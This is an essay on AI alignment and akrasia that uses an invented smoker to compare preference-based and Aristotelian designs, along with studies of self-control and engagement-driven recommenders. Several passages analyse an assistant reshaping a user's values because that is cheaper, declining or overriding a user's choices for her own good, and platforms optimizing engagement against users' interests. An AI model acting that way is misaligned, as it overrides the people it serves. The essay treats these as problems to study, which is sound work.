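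They prove separate results for two kinds of learner. A *no-regret* learner's average shortfall, compared with always acting in the best way, shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can learn which action is best for such a learner by guessing that it's the one she took last, but can't in general learn how much she likes the others. If she always picks the same film, she may love it, or she may like every film equally. The second kind of learner chooses by the exponential rule, using reward estimates that become more accurate over time. An observer who knows *β* can recover the relative sizes of all the rewards from how often she chooses each action, and the average error shrinks with more observations.

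Neither result covers chronic akrasia. Suppose abstaining is worth 10 to Lena and smoking is worth 6, and she smokes every evening. Her average shortfall stays at 4 and never shrinks, so she isn't a no-regret learner by that reward function. She would be one only if smoking were at least as good for her as abstaining, so assuming that she is a no-regret learner already settles the question in favor of smoking. Under the other assumption, her smoking on 27 evenings out of 30 again implies a preference for smoking of about 2.2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they would like to extend their results to more realistic models of human limitations. Their current work deals with what Lena doesn't yet know, so it would be more useful once she has decided to quit and is trying out patches, gum and evening walks to see which she can tolerate.

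## 2019 to 2023: The Aristotelian objection to preference-based AI

Suppose Lena's assistant has solved the problem of inference. It knows that she is inclined to smoke, that she wishes she preferred to abstain, and how strong each attitude is. Jacob Sparks and Ava Thomas Wright, philosophers at California Polytechnic State University, argue in *Human-Centered AI* (2023) that this knowledge wouldn't give the assistant a reason to favor one attitude over the other. They are criticizing the preference-based approach that Russell defended in his 2019 book. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), this approach dominates both the theory and the practice of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve human values.

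### Two models of a rational person

Sparks and Wright call an AI human-centered if its task is to learn people's objectives and help achieve them. They like the idea because it spares designers from writing the objectives down correctly. But a machine that learns a person's objectives from behavior needs a model of that person, and Russell takes his model from economics.

On the economic model, a person has preferences among all the future lives she might live. These preferences are transitive and roughly stable, and she tries to maximize a utility function that represents them. Sparks and Wright call this model *structural* because it requires only that her preferences fit together and that she take suitable means to her ends. She can be perfectly rational in pursuing a foolish or cruel end, provided it fits with everything else she wants.

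The model they derive from Aristotle is *substantive*, meaning that rationality also requires good ends. An obvious objection to attributing this view to Aristotle is that he says we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Russell and others have taken the remark as support for a structural view.

Sparks and Wright reply that Aristotle has an unusual conception of deliberation about means, which he compares to geometry. A geometer constructing a square inside a circle can't use just any method that leaves a square on the page, because every step has to be a legitimate construction. Similarly, an orator aims at *good* persuasion, and he hasn't achieved it if he tricks the audience into believing something false. On this reading, nobody can deliberate well towards a bad end.

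Their example of a bad end is Ebenezer, who is obsessed with money and neglects his relationships and all his other interests. His behavior is consistent. An economic AI would check carefully that he isn't mistaken about what he wants, then help him get richer. An Aristotelian AI would take his true objective to be wealth in a fuller sense: the right amount of money, handled in the right way and compatible with the rest of a good life.

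It sounds odd to tell Ebenezer that his true objective is something he plainly doesn't want. Sparks and Wright reduce this oddness by separating interpreting a person's objectives from assisting with them. They accept that it may be reasonable to give Ebenezer complete authority over how the AI interprets his objectives, but they deny that he should have complete authority over how it assists him. Lena's assistant could likewise accept her account of what she wants and still decline to help with some of it.

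### Sherlock and Carnegie

Sparks and Wright introduce akrasia through Sherlock, an addict who keeps taking a drug against his better judgment. They stipulate that his ends are acceptable, that he knows how the drug harms him, and that no overwhelming desire compels him. Unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he could refrain, so he is akratic by Davidson's definition.

An economic AI has to work out Sherlock's true preference before it can help him. It might accept his stated wish to quit and help him do so, or it might infer from his behavior that he really prefers the drug and help him accept that. An Aristotelian AI would treat the case as a failure of self-control rather than a conflict of preferences. It would take Sherlock's objective from his judgment, not his actions, and help him act as he judges best. Sparks and Wright think this is clearly the better result. Worries about paternalism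 are also weaker than in Ebenezer's case, because Sherlock thinks he should stop.

Sparks and Wright then consider the hierarchical model as a repair, and credit the idea to Sen. Sherlock's desire for the drug expresses a first-order preference, and his judgment that he shouldn't take it expresses a second-order preference not to have the first. They call this promising, since an economic AI could then help him overcome the first-order preference, but they can't find a reason within the economic model for it to do so. On that model, Sherlock's only problem is that his preferences are inconsistent. Changing either one would fix that, so the AI "might just as well" help him stop minding that he wants the drug.

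Their example of a continent person is Carnegie, who gives large sums to charity because he believes he should, although it pains him to part with the money. An economic AI may not distinguish him from someone who gives gladly, because revealed preference makes continence look like virtue. Adding second-order preferences restores the distinction, since Carnegie has a first-order preference against giving and a second-order preference for it. An akratic person has the same kind of conflict but acts on the first-order preference.

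An Aristotelian AI would help Carnegie bring his feelings into line with his choice, so that giving no longer pained him. But an economic AI could also relieve his suffering by persuading him that he owes nobody anything, and he would then keep his money with a clear conscience. Carnegie's case is more worrying than Sherlock's in one respect, because he is already doing the right thing and an AI that aimed only to make him comfortable could lead him to stop.

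### The argument in steps

Applied to Lena, the argument looks like this:

1. An AI can represent Lena's conflict, as a first-order preference for smoking together with a second-order preference for preferring to abstain.
2. The conflict ends if either side changes. She could come to prefer abstaining, or she could come to be content with preferring to smoke.
3. Preference satisfaction values both endings, since in each of them Lena gets what she prefers and has the preference she would like to have.
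4. So a reason to favor one ending has to come from something other than the consistency and satisfaction of her preferences.

Sparks and Wright don't spell out step 3, but their argument needs something like it. A preference-based AI aims to *satisfy* preferences, not just make them consistent, so it could in principle have a reason to prefer one consistent ending over another. Whether it does depends on which of Lena's preferences it uses to judge the endings. Assume her guilt expresses her judgment, so that easing it reverses her second-order preference.

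| Ending | Present first-order preference | Present second-order preference | Preferences she has afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loses the craving and abstains | frustrated | satisfied | both satisfied |
| Loses the guilt and smokes | satisfied | frustrated | both satisfied |

The endings are equally good by the preferences she has afterwards, and each satisfies one of her current preferences while frustrating the other. The AI could weigh her current preferences by strength, but then a strong enough craving would count as a reason to get rid of the guilt.

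Defenders of the economic model have a better answer than this table suggests. In that model, a person's preferences are supposed to rank whole future lives, including the preferences she would have in each. Suppose Lena values a life without the craving at 10 and a life without the guilt at 7. The AI then has a reason to help her quit without needing a theory of what is good for her. This extends Bruckner's single ordering from an evening to a lifetime. If Lena has such a ranking and holds it steadily, step 3 is false of her.

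But someone in Lena's position may well not have such a ranking. In the morning she might put the life without the craving first, and at nine in the evening she might find the life without the guilt more appealing, because the craving and the judgment that divide her over one cigarette also divide her over the two lives. The AI also needs a reason to go by her current ranking, since she may rank the life without guilt first once the guilt has gone. The argument therefore applies to people whose conflict extends to what sort of life they want, and doesn't refute every preference-based AI.

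### Ending the conflict cheaply

If an AI has no reason to favor one ending, its choice may depend on which is easier to bring about. Suppose that helping Lena quit would take 8 units of effort and easing her guilt would take 2, and that her assistant's only instruction is to remove the conflict with as little effort as possible. The assistant would ease her guilt. If the numbers were reversed, it would help her quit, even though her preferences, her judgment and the state of her lungs would be the same.

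Placing more value on ending the conflict doesn't make the assistant help her quit. Let *K* be that value. Helping her quit has a net value of *K* − 8 and easing her guilt *K* − 2, so easing the guilt is better by 6 whatever *K* is. The assistant leaves her alone if *K* is below 2 and eases her guilt if *K* is above 2.

To change the result, the designer has to give quitting some extra value of its own, *w*. The assistant will help Lena quit only if *K* + *w* − 8 is greater than *K* − 2, so *w* must be greater than 6. Step 4 of the argument amounts to the claim that *w* has to come from something other than the consistency of Lena's preferences.

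Virtue and vice are both free of inner conflict, so even if abstaining is right for Lena, the assistant values the two endings equally and picks whichever is easier to bring about. Ebenezer has no inner conflict, so the assistant would have nothing to correct. It might make Huckleberry Finn worse. Huck has been close to Jim for only weeks but has had his conscience all his life, so it could well be easier to end the friendship than to change his conscience.

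Attitudes that are central to a person are usually harder to change, so an AI that minimizes effort will tend to leave them alone. One could defend the easiest solution on these grounds. If Lena's guilt is a shallow leftover from childhood, it should be easy to change, and perhaps it ought to change. But physical dependence also makes a craving hard to change, regardless of how much she cares about smoking. A tobacco company could therefore protect its customers' cravings from the assistant by making cigarettes more addictive.

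### Giving the higher order precedence

The simplest way to supply *w* is to rule that second-order preferences override first-order ones, as Armstrong assumed in 2016. The assistant then helps Lena quit whether quitting costs 8 or 800. The rule has to refer to the second-order preference she has *now*, because otherwise the assistant could satisfy the rule by easing her guilt, which would change that preference, and then serving the new one.

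With that amendment, the rule gives the answers that Sparks and Wright want for Sherlock and Carnegie, but they object that the economic model offers no rationale for the amendment. Watson's rationale was that a second-order preference matters because it reflects a judgment about what is worth doing. An AI that accepts this rationale is already relying on more than the order of the preferences.

The rule also gives bad answers when the second-order preference is bad. Suppose that one Christmas Ebenezer feels an unfamiliar wish to have dinner with his nephew, but regards it as a weakness that will cost him a day's business. He has a first-order preference for dinner and a second-order preference to be rid of that preference. An assistant that gave precedence to the second-order preference would help him overcome a healthy inclination.

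Some people may have no second-order preferences for the rule to favor. Sparks and Wright's Emma daydreams about parties and love affairs, thinks of herself as a good person, and rarely considers what that means. She gives money to one person in need because the sight moves her, then gives nothing to the next, whose situation is much the same. Sparks and Wright call her a wanton, and say that both kinds of AI would encourage her to reflect. The economic AI would do so to help her discover what she really prefers, or perhaps acquire the second-order preferences she lacks. The Aristotelian AI would treat this lack as a gap in her education, and would try to help her learn which ends are good and develop habits such as temperance.

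The two kinds of help differ more than they seem to. Reflection can lead Emma to many different second-order preferences, and the AI's questions will influence which ones she forms. If the AI then puts those preferences above everything else she wants, it lets its own influence override her other wants. An AI that helps people form second-order preferences therefore needs a view about which ones would be good for them to have, or at least about which ways of influencing them are fair.

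### Asking Lena

The assistant could ask Lena whether she would rather lose the craving or the guilt. Asking her is clearly better than consulting a table of costs, and often it would be enough. Many smokers would say without hesitation that they want to lose the craving, would give the same answer the next day, and would be glad to have been asked.

Her answer ranks two states of her second-order preferences, so it expresses a third-order preference:

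- [(*a* ≻ *s*) ≻ (*s* ≻ *a*)] ≻ [(*s* ≻ *a*) ≻ (*a* ≻ *s*)]

With this answer, Lena says she would rather keep wanting to prefer abstaining than become content with preferring to smoke. If she gives the opposite answer, her third-order preference conflicts with her second-order one, and the assistant again has two preferences and no instruction about which to follow. It could ask a fourth-order question, but Lena would probably have trouble understanding it. If the designer has the assistant ask once and accept the answer, her answer settles the matter only because the designer chose that rule.

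An alternative is to ask what Lena *would* say if she knew all the facts and reasoned without mistakes. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers this as one of six things an AI could align with, ranging from a user's literal instructions to moral values. He grants that it would remove many errors. Lena may be wrong about how much a cigarette a day will harm her, for example. But he points out, following Hume, that full information and skill at choosing means are compatible with any end, including harming oneself. A perfectly informed Lena could therefore still give either answer.

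Another reason to ask Lena is that the decision is hers to make. Sparks and Wright themselves appeal to this when they say that taking Sherlock at his word is more respectful of his autonomy. On this view, the assistant should follow Lena's answer because she has authorized it to, whatever the order of the preference she expresses. This view stops the regress, but it rests on a moral principle about who may decide what, so it supports step 4 rather than refuting it. The assistant still has to work out what to do when Lena authorizes something in the morning and reverses it in the evening.

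### Staying uncertain

Russell's machine starts out uncertain about what people want, which he argues gives it a reason to consult them. His main illustration is the off-switch game, in which a robot can act immediately or first give a person the chance to switch it off. Suppose the assistant is considering whether to throw away Lena's cigarettes. Throwing them away is worth 6 if she wants to abstain and −4 if she wants to smoke, and the assistant assigns equal probability to each.

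- If it acts at once, it expects 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1.
- If it lets her stop it, and she does so only when she wants to smoke, it expects 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.

So the AI gives her the chance to stop it. If it were sure that she wanted to abstain, it would expect 6 whether or not it consulted her.

In *Free Will and Machines*, a student essay that applies Frankfurt's ideas to Russell's principles, Li (2021) argues that a machine that learns from behavior detects only the desires people act on. Li also argues that if the machine always remained uncertain about people's preferences, people would have room to start acting on other desires.

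In the calculation, "what Lena wants" is a single unknown fact that her response reveals. But suppose the assistant already knows that she would stop it from throwing the packet away at nine this evening, and that she would be grateful tomorrow if it had gone ahead. It has nothing left to learn about her preferences, but it still has to decide what to do with the packet. Letting her stop it would only reveal which of the two preferences she acts on at nine.

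As a defender of Russell could point out, no real machine will ever be certain about Lena, and doubt about whether her guilt reflects her judgment is a good reason for the assistant to go slowly. But further evidence about her will tend to reduce the assistant's doubt about what she prefers without settling which preference should prevail.

Wright and Sparks (2023) make a related criticism in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*. They agree with Russell that machines should be uncertain about people's ends, but they think uncertainty plays an "ad hoc role" in his account and that it isn't clear what kind of uncertainty a machine needs. They expect a machine that reflects on reasons to have the right kind. Lena's assistant would presumably be uncertain whether quitting is worth the struggle, and it could learn something about that from her doctor even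 when it has nothing left to learn about her preferences.

### Changing neither

The assistant could also leave Lena's craving and guilt as they are and make sure that she can still smoke, quit or think again. This is the most attractive of the alternatives. It rules out talking her out of her judgment just because that is easy, and it avoids changes she might later be unable to reverse.

But Lena will either smoke or abstain this evening, and the assistant's behavior can affect which she does. In the toy model of her evening, she abstains as long as her craving is below 6. Suppose the craving is 5 when the cigarettes are in a drawer and 7 when they are on the table. She is free to smoke in both cases but smokes only in the second. If the assistant's job is to tidy the flat, it must choose between the drawer and the table, and a rule requiring it to preserve her options permits either.

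Options can also disappear while the assistant does nothing. Another year of smoking may make quitting harder and may do lasting damage. A policy of preserving the option to quit could therefore require the assistant to interfere with the smoking.

Refusing to change anything is also a strange response to someone who has asked for help. If Lena begs the assistant to get her into a clinic and it replies that it doesn't alter people's cravings, it has favored her craving over her wish for treatment. The natural amendment is to allow changes she requests, but that brings back the problem of her morning and evening requests.

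This policy is appealing because of the idea that Lena should work out her own life. An AI that aims only to satisfy preferences has no reason to act on that idea unless she prefers to work it out herself, and she might prefer to have it done for her.

### An AI that reasons about ends

Sparks and Wright's remedy is to let the AI consider what is good for the person. Wright and Sparks make the broader proposal that machines should reason about which ends are good as well as how to achieve them. This means responding to what philosophers call *normative reasons*, the considerations that really count in favor of doing something. They argue that a machine that finds efficient means to pointless ends isn't truly intelligent, even if people want those ends. But they don't require machines to be autonomous in Kant's sense, since machines may never be capable of the freedom he had in mind.

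In the example, the remedy supplies *w*. If Lena smokes twenty cigarettes a day, the benefit to her health might make the extra value of quitting 50, far more than the 6 needed to outweigh the extra burden of quitting. If she smokes one cigarette a year and suffers for weeks afterwards because of a severe upbringing, the extra value might be negative, and the assistant should help with the guilt. Lena can have exactly the same first-order and second-order preferences in both cases, but smoking and guilt affect her life differently.

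So an Aristotelian AI has to evaluate a person's judgment before it can decide to help him live up to it, much as Aristotle restricted continence to people who abide by true opinions. Sparks and Wright's discussion of Sherlock can give the impression that the AI should always side with judgment over inclination. They say that an akratic person's objectives show up in his judgments, but they have already stipulated that Sherlock's ends are good. The AI would have to treat Huck's judgment about Jim the same way as Ebenezer's love of money.

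Sparks defended a similar idea in a 2024 blog post, *Machines and Moral Judgment*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, machines that are both generally intelligent and good must be able to make their own moral judgments.

Sparks and Wright argue that AI researchers should respect some features of human rationality that the economic model tends to leave out. They don't claim that the Aristotelian model is superior overall, and they expect that useful hybrids are possible. The remedy still gives a machine considerable authority over how people should live, and they discuss several objections to it.

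### Paternalism

An AI that corrected Ebenezer's ends, strengthened Sherlock's resolve and worked on Carnegie's feelings would be meddlesome at best. Sparks and Wright consider replying that this would be fine if the machine understood the human good better than people do. In that case, Ebenezer might eventually see that he had been greedy, and Sherlock might be grateful for the intervention, but Sparks and Wright think there is a better response.

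Aristotle held that virtue is partly a kind of knowledge, and that this knowledge depends on having the right feelings. A callous person may not notice that someone is grieving, and only a compassionate one can tell how best to help. Sparks and Wright infer that humans have privileged access to facts about the human good, because only humans have the relevant feelings. On this view, a machine built to learn what is good for people could never simply ignore what they do and believe, even if they often act foolishly.

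They add that the machine shouldn't treat the behavior of obviously vicious, akratic or wanton people as evidence of what is good for them. This is sensible but awkward, because a machine can't identify vicious people without already knowing something about what is good. Gabriel raises the same difficulty for any AI that learns ethics by imitating a moral expert, since someone has to decide who the expert is. Perhaps the machine could start from cases that nearly everyone agrees about and revise its view from there. But Lena's case isn't one of them, and her assistant was trying to find out whether she is akratic or merely guilt-ridden.

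Sparks and Wright concede that this response deals better with the worry about control than with the worry about paternalism. People may have a right to run their own lives even when they run them badly. On this view, only Sherlock's *actual* consent could justify coercing him, not the consent he would have given if he had been fully rational.

This objection is strong against locking up Lena's cigarettes but much weaker against declining to buy them for her, since she can still walk to the shop. Sparks and Wright mostly discuss hindering and refusing to assist together, but the distinction seems important because nobody has a general right to help with harming themselves. That difference becomes less clear as people depend more on their machines. If the assistant does all of Lena's shopping and manages her money, refusing to buy cigarettes could come close to preventing her from smoking.

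### Disagreement about the good

Even if some paternalism is acceptable, people disagree about what is good for them. Sparks and Wright state this objection in the terms of the political philosopher John Rawls. Thoughtful people disagree about how to live because the question is hard, for reasons Rawls called the burdens of judgment. Reasonable citizens recognize this, so they don't impose their own complete conception of a good life on each other. An Aristotelian AI that hindered Ebenezer because he had the wrong conception would be imposing one on him.

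Gabriel raised a similar worry three years earlier. He agrees that satisfying people's revealed preferences isn't enough, and he mentions addiction and steep discounting among the reasons people choose things that harm them. He also describes the view that rationality applies to ends, on which someone who devotes their life to counting blades of grass is irrational because the goal is worthless. But he calls this conception of rationality "both contested and indeterminate". Some philosophers reject it, and those who accept it disagree about which ends it requires.

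Gabriel finds more agreement about well-being. Most people accept that a good life includes things like physical health, social relationships, autonomy and a sense of self-worth, though they weigh them differently. An AI that took account of these goods would have a reason not to help people harm themselves. In Lena's case, though, health is a reason to help her quit, autonomy is a reason to let her decide, and a sense of self-worth could support either quitting or no longer feeling guilty. The list improves on an appeal to consistency alone because it identifies what is at stake, but someone still has to weigh these goods. Gabriel thinks designers need a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. He doesn't propose that they find the true moral theory and build it in.

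Sparks and Wright concede that a thinner account of the good, such as John Stuart Mill's liberalism, might be enough. The AI would then defer to people's decisions about their own lives unless those decisions would harm others. It wouldn't help Ebenezer cheat his clerk, but it would let him work through Christmas.

But an AI that followed Mill would have to give up the Aristotelian verdict on Sherlock. If his drug use harms only himself, the AI should defer to his decision, but his judgment and his conduct reflect different decisions. The same problem arises when Lena smokes a cigarette alone. A theory of the good thin enough to avoid the charge of paternalism may be too thin to determine whether the assistant should support her judgment or her conduct.

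Wright had already made a proposal in *Rightful Machines* (2022) that leads to the same difficulty. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, machines that have to resolve moral conflicts should focus on what Kant called duties of right, which everyone could accept, rather than duties of virtue, which are open to dispute in particular cases. Whether Lena should work on her craving or on her conscience looks like a question about virtue.

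### Could anyone build it?

Sparks and Wright describe an economic AI as needing only to observe choices and infer preferences. An Aristotelian AI would also need to know how the things people choose contribute to a good human life. Sparks and Wright accept that this is a harder learning problem and that inferring the good from behavior seems less secure than inferring preferences. They also note that nobody has yet developed the formal tools an Aristotelian AI would require, whereas much of the economic model's appeal lies in its rigor.

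The comparison is too favorable to the economic AI. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the economic AI also needs normative assumptions before it can infer preferences from choices. An AI that treats Sherlock's drug use as a lapse, but not his promises to quit, is already relying on more than his behavior. The Aristotelian AI would need more assumptions of this kind, but it would at least have to state them explicitly.

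Designers could avoid some of the difficulty by choosing a few admirable people and training the machine to help everyone act as those people would. Sparks and Wright point out that the machine would then no longer be human-centered in their sense. Its success would also depend on the designers choosing the right people, and enough of them. This is a version of the problem that human-centered AI was supposed to avoid, that of having to specify the machine's objective correctly in advance.

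The two philosophers returned to the subject in a 2025 article, *Models of rational agency in human-centered AI: the realist and constructivist alternatives*. Realists about reasons hold that what Lena has reason to do doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or would think about it. Constructivists hold that it depends on what people would conclude if they reasoned in the right way.

A realist AI could in principle discover that Lena should quit even if no amount of reflection would persuade her. A constructivist AI that started from her own commitments would have to work out what she would conclude if she reasoned well, so its advice would look less like an imposition. But its designer would have to specify what counts as good reasoning. If good reasoning requires only consistency, Lena could reason well and end up either without the craving or without the guilt.

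## 2009 to 2026: What people want when wanting and judging conflict

An AI that starts from people's own commitments has to find out what those commitments are and how often people act against them. Every number in Lena's story is invented, but psychologists, economists and computer scientists have measured similar conflicts in people renting films, scrolling on their phones and choosing what to read.

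### Choosing for next week and choosing for tonight

Customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post, added films to an online queue and decided when to watch each one after it arrived. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) compared these two decisions for 4,474 customers, who rented 101,545 DVDs over four months in 2006. They all paid a flat monthly fee to have three films at a time, with no late fees, so they could keep a film unwatched for as long as they liked.

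The researchers placed every film on a scale from "want" (mostly short-term value, like an action film) to "should" (mostly long-term benefit, like a documentary). The same customer kept a film about 2 percent longer for each standard deviation it was closer to "should". Customers would therefore be expected to keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary near the "should" end, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, which is near the "want" end.

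Milkman and colleagues also looked for reversals, in which a customer ranked one film above another in her queue but returned the second one first. In 11,964 pairs of films, reversals happened 13.3 percent of the time when the first film was more of a "should" than the second, and 11.3 percent of the time when it was less of one. This difference is small, though the true effect is probably somewhat larger, because in some pairs the second film must have arrived after the customer had already watched the first. But when the researchers separately estimated the effect on how long each customer kept films, it went in the predicted direction for only 55 percent of customers. Those estimates are noisy, since each rests on about 26 films.

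Milkman and colleagues argue against two explanations for why people keep documentaries longer: that they love them, and that they are waiting for the right mood. "Should" films were slightly less popular than others, and as customers gained experience with the service, they kept these films for less extra time, which would be odd if waiting were the best policy. The researchers also asked 121 other people who had rented DVDs why they had watched films out of order. Given three explanations, 64.5 percent said the "want" film was more appealing when the moment came, and 31.4 percent said they were saving the "should" film for the right mood.

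However, nobody asked the Quickflix customers what they thought they should watch. The "should" scores came from 145 American volunteers with an average age of 25, who together rated 500 of the films. A statistical model then estimated scores for the other films from features such as genre. These scores may not match a customer's own view of a film. A retired Australian soldier, for example, might rent *Kokoda Frontline* purely for pleasure. The study therefore shows that choices shift in a predictable direction as the moment of watching approaches, as they do for a hyperbolic discounter, but not that anyone watched *Alien vs. Predator* while judging that she should be watching something else.

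### Limits that people set for themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song came closer to Lena's case by letting people restrict their own future behavior. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. The study tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting.

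The economists randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other. One paid people $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. The other let people set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit on the spot, so someone who wanted to keep scrolling at night was usually bound by the limit she had set earlier.

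Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78 percent of those who had the option set limits that constrained them, and they kept using them to the end. On average, access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. This is hard to explain if people's use of their phones simply reveals what they want, because people content with their use would have no reason to pay for limits on it.

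The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps seems to be partly a habit, in that using them today makes people want them more tomorrow.

Participants knew this. When the economists asked them to predict their use after the bonus ended, they predicted its lasting effect quite accurately. They also learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. The economists' model predicts that someone who acts on what she knows about her habits would start cutting back at once, to make the paid weeks easier, but participants' response was only 12 percent of that prediction. This looks like a mild, measurable version of the knowledge that Aristotle's akratic has but doesn't act on.

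The study's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The economists count someone as having a self-control problem if she uses the apps more today than she would have chosen in advance. The 48 minutes is an estimate from a model, and the limits themselves reduced use by only 22 minutes a day. In the model, using the apps less today also weakens the habit, so she uses them less tomorrow too. As a rough illustration, if every minute saved in one period saved another 0.54 minutes in the next, the total would be 22 × (1 + 0.54 + 0.54² + …) = 22 / 0.46, or about 48.

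Allcott and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, the participants were volunteers and not typical Americans, and the 31 percent depends on assumptions about how demand and habits behave. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and simply offering the limits would probably have had less effect. *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, puts the share at about one third, but it draws on the same 2020 experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

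Participants chose the limits for themselves, so the limits are much better evidence of an inner conflict than a neglected documentary is, but they are weaker evidence of what was good for the participants. Both treatments brought people's screen time closer to what they called ideal. People who received the bonus also scored higher on an index of well-being, but the only clear gains were in concentrating and avoiding distraction. The changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance.

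### What a platform learns from engagement

Companies that recommend content usually learn from engagement, meaning what people click on, share and keep watching. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled a platform that wants to make its users better off but sees only their engagement. Users in this model sometimes choose in the moment what they don't really want, so they can have long sessions and get very little from them. A series of changes to the platform can also raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit.

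A toy example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Lena opens an app to see news from her friends, which is worth 10 to her, and every extra minute of scrolling subtracts 1 from that value. She decides sensibly whether to open the app, but temptation determines how long she stays. At first she scrolls for 5 extra minutes, so the session is worth 5 to her. The platform then makes its videos more tempting and she scrolls for 9, so the session is worth 1. The platform counts the 80 percent increase in extra scrolling time as an improvement. It makes the videos more tempting still, and now she would scroll for 12 extra minutes and lose 2 overall, so she deletes the app.

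More engagement can also be good for her. If the platform had given each extra minute a value of, say, 1, then 9 minutes of scrolling would have brought the session's value to 19. The platform records 9 minutes in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues find that whether more engagement makes users happier depends on how the content changes, so a platform can't judge this from engagement alone.

Lena's departure is at least a signal, but only because temptation in the example affects how long she stays and not whether she opens the app. If she also opens it out of craving, she may never leave, and her usage will look like a loyal user's.

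*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for people with the posts they would have seen in reverse-chronological order. The algorithm amplified emotional posts that were hostile to political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users also didn't prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked. The audit covers only Twitter as it was in 2023, but it shows that a large, well-funded system trained on behavior can fail to give people what they say they want.

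Milli and colleagues then examined what would happen if the ranking relied on users' stated preferences instead. People would see less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with their existing views. A stated preference about a post also isn't necessarily a second-order preference. Someone who says she would rather not see an angry post may dislike it but have no preference about what she likes.

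### Recommending what people would ideally want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built separate recommenders for the two sides of the conflict. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles and asked them how much they *actually* wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then trained one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. The "ideal" models were more likely to suggest an article with personal finance tips, while the "actual" models were more likely to suggest one about a paternity scandal.

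In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated 42 of the posts and were then recommended one of ten other articles. Depending on their group, this was the article they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the "actual" and "ideal" recommendations would have differed. The figures below are average ratings on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

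| Measure | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A company that compared the two systems by clicks or enjoyment would choose the first, but if it asked people whether they felt better off, it would choose the second. The people, articles and algorithms are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on which measure the company uses.

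Even so, the experiment may make serving ideal preferences look easier than it is. Khambatta and colleagues used the first group's answers to simulate what each algorithm would have recommended. On a 100-point scale, people ideally wanted to read the "ideal" article about 15 points more than the "actual" one, but they actually wanted to read the "actual" article only about 4 points more than the "ideal" one. The typical participant therefore gave up very little of what she actually wanted, whereas Lena would have to give up something she badly wants. People might be grateful for a recommendation that serves their ideals if they give up only 4 points, but resent it if they have to give up 40.

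The "better off" ratings may also be weak evidence that the articles helped people. Someone who thinks she should read more about personal finance will probably say that an article about it did her good, so her rating may largely repeat the opinion that got her the article. To find out whether reading it helped, someone would have to check on her savings a year later. The experiment involved one article and one sitting, so it didn't test whether people who said they would use the service again would do so.

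One unplanned finding bears on Aristotle's idea that people acquire inclinations by acting. Among participants who had not chosen to read their article but had to read it anyway, those with an "ideal" article said they were more likely to read similar articles in future than those with an "actual" one. There was no such difference among participants who had chosen to read their article. Perhaps being made to read something worthwhile gives people a slight taste for it. But this is only weak evidence, because the difference between the two groups was only borderline significant, and the people who turn down a finance article aren't the same sort of people as those who turn down a scandal.

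### Which side observers take for the real person

Khambatta and colleagues asked people about their own ideals, but often someone else has to interpret the conflict, such as a friend, a doctor or a person paid to rate a chatbot's answers. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers tend to find a person's "true self" in whatever the observers themselves consider morally good. They don't consistently place it in the person's reflective judgment, where Frankfurt's early work suggests it lies, or in the spontaneous urge.

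Their third study gave people a case with the same structure as Lena's. Some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for people who engaged in homosexual behavior, but who concluded on reflection that homosexuality was acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with other men, but who concluded on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. Everyone judged whether the man's *belief* was part of his true self. Liberals tended to count the accepting belief as part of the man's true self but not the condemning one, and conservatives tended to do the opposite.

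In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman registered their plans in advance and repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. Participants judged whether a change in a person, such as from promiscuous to monogamous or from sexist to egalitarian, expressed that person's true self. Both results held up, though the general preference for morally good changes was weaker than in the original and the influence of participants' politics was much stronger. The general pattern therefore has good support, but Lee and Feldman left out the third study, which most resembles Lena's conflict, partly because it deals with a sensitive subject on which American attitudes are changing fast.

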